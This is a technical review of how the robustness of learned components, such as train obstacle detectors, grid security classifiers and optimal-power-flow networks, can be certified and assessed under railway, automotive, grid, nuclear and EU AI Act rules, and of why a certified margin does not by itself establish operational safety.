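The certified perturbations are tiny, as with smoothing. An ε of 0.1 spread evenly over a colour image of this size changes each value by about one-seventieth of a grey level.

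Pixel accuracy is also a poor measure of obstacle detection. A person far down the track might occupy 800 of the million pixels, and a network that missed all 800 could still score above 99.9 per cent. Massena and colleagues therefore also certify the share of an object's pixels that the network could miss. They tested this on medical images of bowel polyps. At ε = 0.1, the certificate guaranteed only that the network would miss no more than 61 per cent of the polyp pixels on average under perturbation, and at ε = 0.3, no more than 87 per cent. These percentages include pixels that the network missed without any perturbation.

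To estimate the upper bound, the researchers attacked a network on 500 photographs of pets and kept the most damaging of three attacks for each image. The gap between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack widened as ε grew, which could mean that the certificate is too conservative, that the attacks missed the worst perturbations, or both.

An assessor without the weights could find an upper bound independently, because some attacks need only queries. However, the assessor would depend on the supplier's evidence about L for the lower bound.

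### Three standards for road vehicles

Three road-vehicle standards divide hazards by their cause. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer et al., 2025), a white paper from the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes how the standards fit together.

ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software and grades the risk by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. At the higher levels, it limits hardware failure rates. For software, it prescribes methods such as static analysis and fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce faults. A camera network that fails to detect a pedestrian because of low sun may have no fault in this sense, because every part may be working as designed.

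ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Engineers look for triggering conditions, meaning circumstances such as low sun that expose a weakness in the design, and then reduce the resulting risk. This is close to what EASA calls robustness, but the evidence consists of scenarios rather than a certified distance.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on data, training and testing for AI. According to Scholz and colleagues, it defines robustness as keeping performance acceptable despite input variations that are reasonably expected and do not change the input's meaning. EASA would call this stability. ISO/IEC 24029, the international standard that the Alstom engineers cite, defines robustness much more broadly, as maintaining performance under any circumstances. A supplier that sells the same detector to a carmaker and a railway should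 therefore ask which definition each customer uses.

Zeller and Schnitzer point out that ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify safety requirements for AI components. A manufacturer has to choose its own perturbations, tolerances and pass marks. Scholz and colleagues show how this can work for a network that replaces a physical sensor by estimating the angle of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages.

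They first simulated how errors in the angle affect the motor's speed, and used the results to choose a tolerance of 3° either way. They then listed plausible disturbances, including current readings up to 5 per cent too high or too low. Finally, they required the output to stay within the tolerance with a probability of at least 95 per cent under each disturbance. The tolerance is thus based on how errors affect the whole system, which is true of few of the certificates discussed earlier.

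The network passed the tests for noise, scaling errors and several kinds of sensor fault. The passes for missing and frozen readings mean little, because Scholz and colleagues altered only 1 per cent of the data to simulate these faults. A network could fail on every altered reading and still pass if it did well on the other 99 per cent. They also report percentages without confidence bounds.

A constant offset in the readings caused more trouble, and the white paper relies on monitoring in service to deal with any offset that remains. But none of the four monitoring methods tested detected offsets adequately. The network runs on a chip that meets ASIL D, the highest automotive safety integrity level, but that is not evidence about the network's errors.

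### How much of the problem comes from AI

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the difficulty would remain even if engineers wrote every rule by hand. It is a position paper by university researchers and engineers from companies including Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Deutsche Bahn. In their view, many problems that people attribute to AI come from the open world in which vehicles operate, where no developer can foresee every situation.

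The paper therefore recommends analysing the vehicle's behaviour before deciding how to implement it. Its hypothetical example is an automated car that approaches a row of parked vehicles, from between which a pedestrian is about to step out. The analysis proceeds as follows:

1. The hazardous behaviour is continuing along the lane too fast to stop in time.
2. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.
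3. The cause is a gap in the specification, which never mentioned hidden areas that might contain people.
4. The remedy is to require the car to respond to such areas. If the car uses learned components, the training data must also include labelled examples of them.

Only the last part of the remedy concerns AI. A hand-written program with the same specification would make the same mistake. A robustness certificate would not reveal the mistake, because the camera network's output, that no pedestrian is visible, is correct. That output could stay the same under every perturbation within a wide margin while the car drives too fast.

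Nolte and colleagues accept that some problems are specific to learned components, including the sensitivity to slight input changes that robustness certificates address. They also point out that a link between the two kinds of analysis is missing, because ISO/PAS 8800 starts from requirements that engineers have already derived for the whole vehicle but does not explain how to turn them into performance targets for a network. The motor example makes this link for a single angle and speed. Nolte and colleagues call for further research on how to make it for a camera in city traffic.

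### Who judges the evidence

Before a train enters service, an independent assessor examines the supplier's safety case, and the authority then decides whether to authorise the train. Because the standards give no accepted route for learned components, much depends on whether the assessor finds the supplier's argument convincing.

Road vehicles in Europe need type approval, which a national authority grants before a manufacturer can sell a new model. A separate testing organisation usually examines the vehicle and its documents. Since 2021, UN Regulation No. 157 has covered automated systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The UN forum for vehicle rules has also worked on a general regulation for automated driving systems, with adoption planned for mid-2026. This regulation combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and reports from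 vehicles in service.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The regulator does not approve vehicles before they go on sale, but it can test them afterward and order a recall. A carmaker that buys a sealed detector may therefore be the only party other than the supplier to assess it before the public uses it.

The railway numbers are more explicit than those for road vehicles, but they apply to whole functions. The SIL rates limit hazards per hour, and safe.trAIn's 1 per cent figure limits missed demands. Neither EN 50716 nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a minimum ε for a learned detector. An assessor who thinks a supplier's ε is too small must argue from the ODD, for example by measuring how much a dirty lens changes a real image.

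## What power grids and nuclear plants require

Grid rules specify what the whole grid must withstand, whatever tools its operators use. The main rule, N−1, requires a grid with N elements in service (lines, transformers and generators) to stay within its limits after losing any one of them. A certificate for a learned component is useful to an operator if it helps show that the grid still meets this rule.

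### Where learned components enter grid operation

Security assessment checks whether a given state of the grid meets the N−1 rule. Learned classifiers suit this task because operators have many states to check and a classifier can be much faster than the conventional calculation. In a test by Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis on a grid with 14 buses (nodes), the conventional calculation took 0.22 seconds on average and their neural network took 0.00007 seconds.

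Optimal power flow (OPF) is the search for the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's limits. A neural network can learn to predict these settings. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, report predictions between 40 and 60,000 times faster than a conventional solver.

Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine are inputs to both tasks. A forecast has no security limit of its own, but the assessor can use its usual error to determine how large a perturbation the other components have to withstand.

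Operators can also relieve an overloaded line by changing the connections inside a substation, which redirects the power. If ten elements can each connect to either of two busbars, there are up to 1,024 arrangements, too many for a person to compare under pressure. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) outlined how the French transmission operator RTE imagined an assistant for such decisions. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) described AI as not yet robust enough for real-time operation.

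### Physical limits as a specification

Every power line has a rating that defines when it is overloaded, whereas no formula defines "person on the track". Given the loads and generator outputs, a power-flow calculation gives the flow on each line, which can be compared with the line's rating. Repeating the calculation with each element removed in turn tests the N−1 rule. An assessor can therefore calculate the correct label for any input, including inputs that the supplier never considered, without human labelling.

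The inputs also have a natural range, such as 0 to 200 MW for a load. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, notes in its robustness guideline that guarantees over all possible inputs are harder to specify when single inputs have no meaning of their own. This is less of a problem for load values, which are meaningful by themselves, than for pixels, which have little meaning individually.

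The specification still depends on which power flow calculation is used and which outages are checked. The simpler "DC" calculation ignores voltage changes, losses and reactive power (power that flows back and forth without doing work), while the "AC" calculation includes them but is nonlinear. In one of Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's studies on a grid with 162 buses, "safe" meant safe against the loss of any one of five lines, so a state could pass that test and still fail the full N−1 rule.

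### A margin in megawatts

Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 100 MW, supply a town that also has a wind farm. The town uses 150 MW and the wind farm produces 90 MW, so the lines bring in 60 MW. If one line fails, the other has to carry the full import, so the state is secure as long as the import is at most 100 MW.

If the load ranges from 0 to 200 MW and wind output from 0 to 300 MW, as in Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's nine-bus grid, an L∞ distance of r allows the load to rise by 200r MW while wind output falls by 300r MW. Together, these changes add 500r MW to the import, which reaches 100 MW at r = 0.08, when the load is 166 MW and wind output is 66 MW.

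A classifier that labels the original state secure with a certified margin of 0.05 gives the same label for every load from 140 to 160 MW and every wind output from 75 to 105 MW. The highest import in that region is 85 MW, so the label is correct throughout. A second classifier has a certified margin of 0.10, which covers loads up to 170 MW and wind down to 60 MW. At those two limits the import is 110 MW, and losing one line would overload the other by 10 MW. Because the second certificate is valid, the classifier must wrongly label part of the region secure.

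The margin also has to cover what can change before the next check. If the wind farm can lose 20 MW in 15 minutes, the first classifier's margin is too small, even though the grid would stay secure.

An assessor can find the correct labels for a whole region with few calculations. In the DC approximation, if generators keep their settings after an outage, the secure states form a convex set, so a box-shaped region is secure if all its corners are. The box has 16 corners with four inputs and 537 million with 29, but the assessor can calculate the worst corner for each line and outage directly because the flows are linear. These calculations establish the correct labels but do not prove that the classifier gives them.

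### Verified security classifiers

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis applied their white-box method to classifiers for four cases. Small-signal stability, in the third, means that small oscillations die away.

| Grid | Inputs | Security test | Test accuracy | Unsafe states labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 4 | DC, six outages | 98.3% | 11 of 1,174 |
| 162 buses | 17 | DC, 24 outages | 99.4% | 11 of 1,493 |
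| 14 buses | 4 | AC, nearly all line outages, plus small-signal stability | 99.8% | 0 of 1,485 |
| 162 buses | 29 | AC, five outages, uncertain loads and wind | 90.5% | 609 of 13,944 |

Accuracy alone can be misleading. On the 14-bus grid, only 15 of the 1,500 test states were safe, so a classifier that labelled every state unsafe would have scored 99.0 per cent. In the last case, about one in six of the 3,757 states that the classifier labelled safe was actually unsafe.

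Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis propose the classifier as a fast screen. Operators would run a full calculation only for states that it marks as critical. This would correct false alarms, but nobody would examine the 609 unsafe states that the classifier labelled safe.

In the 162-bus DC case, the proofs showed that more than 99 per cent of test states kept a correct label under every perturbation of up to 1 per cent of each input's range. At 10 per cent, the solver found perturbations that wrongly changed the label for 129 of the 3,000 states. In the nine-bus case, adding 1,152 such counterexamples to the training data raised accuracy from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent for a version of the network with most weights set to zero.

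The network before retraining also shows how a proof about a network can conflict with the physics. The solver proved that the network labelled a state safe whenever every input was in the lowest 32.7 per cent of its range. According to a very large sample of conventional calculations, the truly safe region ended at 31.7 per cent. The difference is only 2 MW of load and 3 MW of wind, but it means that the network labelled some unsafe states safe.

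Verification became difficult as the networks grew. For the 162-bus DC classifier, which had four layers of 100 neurons, the solver found no answer within 50 minutes. With 80 per cent of the weights set to zero, the solver needed 22 seconds.

### Worst violations in optimal power flow

Unlike a classifier's wrong label, the error of a network that predicts optimal power flow (OPF) can be measured in megawatts. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, calculated the largest possible error for networks that predict DC solutions on seven test grids. Each network had three layers of 50 neurons and took the loads as inputs, each of which could vary between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. A solver searched the whole range for the loads that would push a line furthest beyond its limit.

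| Buses | Maximum total load (MW) | Average overload on test data (MW) | Worst overload in 100,000 samples (MW) | Proven worst overload (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 315 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 283 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 6,254 | 1.02 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 1,251 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 1.35 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 7,239 | 2.07 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 23,526 | 96.13 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

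On the 118-bus grid, the proven worst overload was 33 times the worst sampled overload and almost 400 times the average. The average violation of generator limits on the same grid was 8 MW, the worst sampled violation was 149 MW, and the proven worst was 998 MW, nearly a quarter of the total load. On the 57-bus grid, the solver proved that no permitted load pattern could overload a line.

The proof does not estimate how likely the worst pattern is. Real loads tend to rise and fall together because people in neighbouring towns cook and heat their homes at similar times. A pattern with some loads at 60 per cent and others at 100 per cent may therefore never occur. An operator could rule out implausible patterns by adding constraints on the inputs, but would then have to justify the constraints.

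Each figure is also an average over five trained networks, but an operator would install only one. Le and Cao complain that verification research, including work on power systems, often does not quantify the uncertainty that training introduces.

The guarantees assume a fixed set of connections, so they no longer hold when a line is out for maintenance. Verification took roughly five minutes per network on average across the seven grids. At that rate, repeating it for the 118-bus grid with each of its 186 lines out in turn would take about 15 hours, not counting any retraining.

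Venzke and colleagues found the worst violations at the edge of the permitted range of loads. When they narrowed the range by 8 percentage points at each end, the worst violations on the three grids they examined fell to less than a fifth of their original size. A supplier can therefore reduce large violations by training a neural network on a wider range than the operator will use. A buyer without access to the weights can at least ask for the training range and check that the intended ODD lies well inside it.

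Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis reduced the worst violations by building the grid's equations into a neural network's training (*Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, 2021).

### The harder AC problem

Giraud and colleagues extended the guarantees to AC grids with 57 to 793 buses. They compared two designs. In one, a "power" network predicts the generators' settings, and a conventional solver then works out the voltages and flows. In the other, a "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas give everything else.

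The researchers trained each design once in the ordinary way and once with a penalty on its worst possible violation. The table shows how far the voltage networks could exceed the limits on generator output, converted to megawatts at 100 MW per unit, the usual base for these test grids.

| Buses | Worst on 5,000 test states, with penalty (MW) | Proven upper bound, ordinary training (MW) | Proven upper bound, with penalty (MW) |
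|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 30 | 6,889 | 73 |
| 118 | 148 | 7,098 | 232 |
| 300 | 370 | 17,185 | 1,720 |
| 793 | 76 | 382,000 | 466 |

Unlike the DC figures, these bounds are not exact. The bound of 382,000 MW is about 29 times the 793-bus grid's total load. Giraud and colleagues attribute such values to loose approximations and time limits on the search. With the penalty, the true worst violation on that grid is between 76 and 466 MW.

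Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all operational constraints, meaning that they calculated a bound for each one, not that the networks satisfied them all. On the 793-bus grid, the proven bound on voltage violations was 0.35 of the nominal voltage, even with the penalty. Grids normally keep voltages within about a tenth of nominal, so this bound does not show that the grid would operate acceptably, and the researchers accept that it might have to be lowered before wide use.

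Totals can hide local errors here too. The penalised network for the 793-bus grid matched 98.7 per cent of total active demand, where surpluses in some places cancelled shortfalls in others, but only 84.9 per cent on average at individual loads.

### What queries and a simulator can recover

An assessor without access to the component's weights can run it on chosen states and pass each answer to a grid simulator, which calculates any constraint violation in megawatts. This sampling can underestimate the worst case. In Venzke and colleagues' samples for the 118-bus grid, the largest violation was 15.6 MW, but the true worst case was 510.8 MW.

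More random samples would close the gap slowly. With 99 loads, the range has about 6 × 10²⁹ corners, and a random sample almost never lands near one. The assessor can do better with a directed search, changing one load at a time, keeping the changes that increase the violation and repeating from many starting points. On many grids it makes sense to start with the lines next to the "slack" generator, which makes up any difference between predicted generation and demand. The worst overload occurred on one of these lines in 24 of Venzke and colleagues' 35 trained networks. A directed search still gives only a lower limit on the worst case.

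Random sampling can support a probabilistic claim instead. Suppose the assessor draws 100,000 fresh load patterns independently and finds no overload above 15.6 MW. The scenario approach then gives 99 per cent confidence that at most about 1 in 22,000 patterns drawn in the same way would cause a larger overload. The worst case could still be 510.8 MW, provided that such cases are rare.

Testing time depends on the speed of the simulator rather than that of the component. At 0.22 seconds per state, the 4,603 failure-free tests needed for a p_max of 0.001 take 17 minutes. The tests for a p_max of one in a million take 12 days on one machine, or less if they are split across several.

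An assessor can also check line flows by sampling inputs and running the neural network together with the solver that receives its settings. Giraud and colleagues could prove limits for the generator settings but not for the resulting line flows, because the solver improves its answer step by step and the verification tool has no single formula through which to carry its bounds. On the 300-bus grid, the worst line violation in the test states rose from 1.20 to 1.77 units after training with the penalty, even though the proven bounds on the generator settings had improved.

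### Switching agents and AI4REALNET

A switching agent acts repeatedly, so assessors have to simulate whole episodes. Many published tests use Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions in which a controller keeps a simulated grid running while an "opponent" disconnects lines.

Learned agents can do badly when tested against an opponent. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports such a test on a small 14-bus grid, using twelve configurations of an agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. None completed an episode against the opponent, and all survived less than 5 per cent of the time steps.

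The European research project AI4REALNET studies how such agents could work with human operators. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) describes the project's concern with explainability, working conditions and operators' requirements. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) entered the project's 2026 L2RPN challenge with a controller that has no learned decision rule, described in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. The controller uses approximate formulas and optimisation to select promising actions, simulates each one over the next ten minutes with the full AC equations, and applies the best.

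The controller completed 189 of 208 final scenarios on a 118-bus grid. If the scenarios were independent, the failure rate for similar scenarios would be at most about 15 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence, by the exact binomial bound. That is a good result in the competition but far below the reliability of a real grid.

Part of the controller's method also depends on the competition's rule that the opponent cancels an attack in a region if any line it could attack there is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region when the grid can tolerate it. This would not prevent outages caused by a storm, and on a real grid a missing line usually makes the next failure harder to withstand. Krame Kadurha and colleagues state this dependence openly, but an assessor who saw only the success rate would miss it. A test of a black-box agent should therefore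 vary how outages arise as well as when.

AI advice is easier to introduce when a person can check it the day before it is used. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) cites GridOptions, a tool for planning switching actions a day ahead on a real network. Planning a day ahead gives operators time to run full N−1 calculations on each suggestion.

### The EU AI Act

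The EU AI Act regulates uses of AI according to risk. Its high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water and in the management of road traffic. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes these as safety components in critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger people's lives and health.

The Act's recitals describe a safety component as one that directly protects the infrastructure or people but is not needed for the system to function. Among the learned components in a control room, a network that disconnects faulty lines seems to fit this description, a demand forecaster probably does not, and an OPF network that mainly saves money is hard to place. A supplier has to determine first whether its component qualifies, because most of the duties below apply only to high-risk systems.

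Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. This resembles Levy and Perl's two-stage scheme, except that the provider, not the authority, chooses p_max.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup plans, and providers must guard against deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples. The article gives no figures, but it directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of robustness the provider tested, which a buyer can then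 check by querying the system.

The provider of an AI component for the grid assesses its own compliance. It reviews its quality management and technical documentation, then signs a declaration, and no outside body has to examine the component. A grid operator that buys a black-box component may therefore be the first independent party to test it. An operator that builds its own component is the provider and takes on the provider's duties. AI in some regulated products, such as lifts, instead follows the procedure in the law covering those products, which may involve an outside assessor.

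The EU has postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including grids, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act leaves aircraft, trains and road vehicles to their own sector laws, but the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A learned traffic-light controller could therefore fall directly under Articles 9 and 15, but a car's obstacle detector would not.

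### Standards and Spain's guideline

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into testable requirements. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The main standard for robustness will be prEN 18229-2, which was still a draft when AESIA revised its guideline in December 2025.

The international robustness standard ISO/IEC 24029 is already available. AESIA refers providers to Part 1 for methods that do not use formal proof and to Part 2 for formal methods. Unlike a harmonised standard, ISO/IEC 24029 does not give providers who follow it a legal presumption of conformity.

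AESIA's guideline is advice with no legal force. It uses several properties to describe robustness, and some of them match claims that an assessor can test:

- **Stability** limits how much the output may change when inputs vary within a stated domain, which is close to a certified margin.
- **Sensitivity** also limits changes in the output but suits components that return numbers, such as a dispatch in megawatts.
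- **Reachability** concerns whether a system acting over many steps reaches its goals or enters a state that it should avoid, as in a closed-loop claim.

Under the guideline, providers should verify robustness both locally, around particular inputs, and globally, over the whole valid range. The guideline suggests making local tests as extensive as possible to overcome their limits. This helps find weak points but does not by itself guarantee global robustness.

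AESIA places the certification of a model's robustness in the technical documentation, alongside the provider's other evidence. It says that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness but that testing it requires some form of formal analysis. Its own example is more lenient, since the provider of a system that helps decide on promotions finds no suitable formal method and combines statistical and empirical tests instead. A supplier of a sealed grid component could argue for the same treatment, but the exact worst-case results for DC power flow make it harder to claim that no formal method exists.

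The provider also chooses the metrics and thresholds. AESIA gives a six-step procedure that runs from setting objectives to deciding whether the results meet them. If they do not, the provider returns to an earlier step. AESIA's example tests a public authority's detector of false police reports by changing 5 per cent of the words at random. For a grid, the change would be a number of megawatts, which an operator could take from its forecast errors.

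### Grid reliability standards and nuclear principles

In North America, the reliability organisation NERC writes mandatory standards for the main transmission grid. Its planning standard, TPL-001, requires the grid to perform acceptably after the loss of a single element (the N−1 criterion). Its operating standard, TOP-001, requires transmission operators to ensure that the grid's present state and possible outages are assessed at least every 30 minutes. The EU's guideline on transmission system operation sets comparable N−1 duties.

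These standards specify what the grid must withstand, but not which software does the calculation. An operator that relied on a learned classifier would still be responsible if the classifier's errors led to a breach of the N−1 rule. The operator therefore has a reason to demand a limit on how often the classifier labels unsafe states as safe, even though the standards do not set one.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles in September 2024, in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to start from established nuclear safety engineering and to match the scrutiny to the consequences if the AI fails and how much it does without a person. Software that advises engineers about a worn pump would need less evidence than a function that could shut down a reactor.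 Le and Cao mention PRO-AID, a reactor-monitoring tool from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, as an example of deep learning in a safety-critical field.

A function that responds to rare faults has a target failure rate per demand, as safe.trAIn's obstacle detector does. If a plant's safety analysis allowed one failure in 10,000 demands, the zero-failure rule would require about 46,000 successful tests for 99 per cent confidence. Real faults are far too rare to provide that many tests, so nearly all of them would have to run on a plant simulator.

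Article 15 of the AI Act, the two NERC standards and the three regulators' principles do not set a minimum ε or a p_max for a learned component. The supplier or operator has to derive both from the limits of the grid or plant. If a line has 15 MW to spare after the worst single outage, a dispatch network would pass if its proven worst error added 10 MW to that line's flow, but not if it added 20 MW.

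## Why a certified margin is not yet operational safety

A train with a certified obstacle detector can still hit someone on the track, even if the certificate is valid. To get from "certified within ε" to "safe in service", an assessor also has to show that:

- the disturbances that occur in service stay within ε,
- the inputs used for certification resemble those that the component will receive,
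- the certified outputs are correct, and
- the remaining errors are too rare, too brief or too harmless to cause an accident.

### Weather outside the certified margin

A certificate for a clear image does not cover the same scene in fog, because fog changes the image by far more than the certified margin. A component with wide margins on clear images might still perform well in fog, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

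In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested smoothed image classifiers under fifteen simulated disturbances at five strengths, calculating a new certified radius for each altered image. In the table, a wrong answer counts as a radius of zero. FourierMix, their own training method, adds images with altered coarse and fine patterns and penalises inconsistent answers.

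| Average certified radius (L2) | Clear images | Noise, pixelation, compression | Blur, distortion | Fog, frost, snow, brightness, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images), trained on noise | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-10, FourierMix | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |
| ImageNet, trained on noise | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |
| ImageNet, FourierMix | 0.750 | 0.567 | 0.387 | 0.239 |

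On ImageNet, the classifier trained with noise lost 74 per cent of its average radius under the weather and lighting changes. Wrong answers count as a radius of zero, so this figure combines extra mistakes with smaller margins, which an assessor would want reported separately. Sun and colleagues attribute the loss to the training noise, which prepares a network for changes in fine detail but not across large areas of the picture. They argue that the images were not simply too hard, because other models, trained for robustness but without certificates, kept high accuracy on CIFAR-10 versions of them.

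Better training helped, but the FourierMix classifier still lost 68 per cent of its radius on ImageNet. Most of its gain on ImageNet came from penalising inconsistent answers. Adding a simpler penalty of this kind to ordinary noise training had already raised the weather figure from 0.155 to 0.220.

Other evidence is more favourable to norm-bounded robustness. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) cites work in which adversarially trained models, trained on small worst-case perturbations, also coped well with common image disturbances. The two findings are compatible because the training methods differ and a model can cope well without a certificate. Neither finding lets an assessor infer performance in fog from a margin measured on clear images.

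A better reply to the objection is to certify robustness to the disturbance itself, as smoothing over brightness does. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to transformations such as zoom blur. Its accuracy under attack was always higher than its certified accuracy, as a valid certificate requires, and it outperformed earlier methods on most of the simulated disturbances tested. But the certificate covers only the modelled transformation, and real fog may differ from the model.

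*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) certifies average accuracy over a whole collection of inputs instead. Its guarantee bounds how much accuracy can fall when the collection shifts by a given Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change that turns one collection into the other. The assessor doesn't need to know which images will change. However, an average shift of 0.1 could mean that every image moves by 0.1 or that one in ten moves by 1.0, so the guarantee allows severe failures in a small share of cases. The assessor also needs evidence of how far a winter's images will lie from the test images.

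### Inputs that do not match the operational profile

The test images may differ from those in service even if nothing disturbs the camera. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives three causes: the training data may leave out part of the ODD, a simulator may produce unrealistic data, or rare situations may become more common. Training usually minimises the average error, so a network tends to be less accurate in rare situations, and its overall error rate rises if they become more common.

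An assessor who has measured the failure rate separately in each condition needs new exposure weights, but no new tests, when the frequency of those conditions changes. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, suggest taking the weights from sources such as weather records and vehicle sales figures. The paper sets out a safety case that connects a perception component's errors to crashes.

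Weather records can still give the wrong weights, because bad visibility and dangerous situations tend to coincide. Salay and colleagues point out that rain is more likely when the road is slippery. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of obstacles in rain and 0.01 per cent in dry weather. If it rains 10 per cent of the time, its average miss rate weighted by time is about 0.11 per cent. If 40 per cent of dangerous situations happen in rain, its average miss rate over those situations is 0.41 per cent, nearly four times as high.

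Reweighting cannot account for conditions that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues propose a separate allowance for these conditions and suggest basing it on a US catalogue of crash types that covers 99.4 per cent of reported crashes involving light vehicles. They acknowledge that this assumes automated vehicles crash in the same ways as human drivers. The assumption is doubtful for a learned detector, which might miss a person any driver would see.

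The National Academies conclude that nobody can check before deployment whether the data include every important kind of novelty. Levy and Perl accept a version of this limit, writing that a material change in the environment immediately invalidates the certified failure rate. They want a runtime monitor to trigger a fallback when conditions fall outside the certified domain, but the monitor may depend on the same cameras as the AI component and may also make mistakes.

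### Outputs that are stable but wrong

The National Academies describe a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. If it labeled a dog in the snow as a bear, the wrong answer could have a wide certified margin, because small changes to the pixels would not remove the snow.

Certified accuracy partly meets the objection that a certified answer can still be wrong, because it counts only correct answers. If a detector has 80 per cent certified accuracy on labelled test images, the other 20 per cent include all its mistakes on those images. In service, however, images arrive without labels, and a wide margin on a new image does not show whether the detector's answer is correct.

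Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75 per cent of the time. The smoothing formula still gives every input a certified radius of 0.67σ.

A certified margin gives limited protection against deliberate attacks. An input that an attacker has already altered can still be certified. An attacker may also use a different distance measure from the one in the certificate. Someone who can see the certificates learns where not to search and may therefore find a successful attack faster. An operator who sees the word "guarantee" may also neglect other defences.

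The point about altered inputs is weaker if the attacker's strength has a known limit. Suppose an altered image arrives with a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker could have moved it by at most 0.3. The original image then lies within the certified radius and must have the same class, so the attack did not change the answer. If the answer is wrong, it was also wrong before the attack. This argument requires the operator to certify images as they arrive and to justify the limit of 0.3. A sticker on a sign or a rotated camera could easily change the image by more than that.

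In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues also answer two defences of certification. The first is that any improvement makes a model more secure, even if the protection is incomplete. They accept this but think a false sense of security is likely to outweigh the benefit, based on an argument about how people behave rather than a study of operators. The second defence is that researchers write for technical readers and easier tools will come later. Cullen and colleagues reply that managers without the technical background will also rely on the results, so researchers need to explain the limits now.

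These disagreements concern how people use certificates, not whether the proofs are valid. An assessor can answer much of the criticism by reporting the distance measure, the value of ε and the certified accuracy together. Keeping the margins of individual inputs confidential would address most of the concern about helping attackers.

### Harmless errors and late answers

Most detection errors do not cause accidents. A car's detector may miss a vehicle 200 metres away in another lane without affecting the drive, whereas missing one 20 metres ahead could be fatal. A component that would be safe in use can therefore fail certification if every changed output counts as a failure.

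Salay and colleagues divide the path from error to crash into steps. In simplified form, for each hazardous scenario,

crash rate = rate of the scenario × P(dangerous pattern of misses | scenario) × P(crash | that pattern).

Suppose a car comes up behind a stopped vehicle once every 100 hours, the detector produces a dangerous pattern of misses in one such approach in 10,000, and half of those patterns lead to a crash. The crash rate for this scenario is then 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The assessor adds up the rates for all listed scenarios, plus the allowance for unlisted ones.

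The component's behaviour mainly affects the middle factor. To estimate this factor, Salay and colleagues count only hazardous errors, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres, and test separately in conditions such as rain or glare. This is more useful than measuring overall accuracy. However, their confidence bound uses the normal approximation, and an assessor should use the exact binomial bound instead when misses are rare.

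*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) uses a similar calculation for motorway driving. It multiplies the rate of severe perception errors by the share of driving that involves a potentially dangerous traffic situation. If that share were 5 per cent, severe errors could be 20 times as frequent as the vehicle failures that the target allows. The model assumes that the error rate does not depend on speed, but the paper questions this because a faster vehicle needs to detect objects further away.

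A correct answer can also come too late. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs almost a kilometre to stop. If its detector first recognises a person at 500 metres, the train will still be moving at about 112 km/h when it reaches them, even if every output from 500 metres onwards is correct and has a wide margin.

Processing time delays the system's response. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an experimental pedestrian braking system, therefore requires the detector to process at least ten images per second. According to the paper, reacting faster than that would hardly shorten the total braking distance. A certificate could include a time limit by counting late outputs as unacceptable, but the usual definition of a margin does not include timing.

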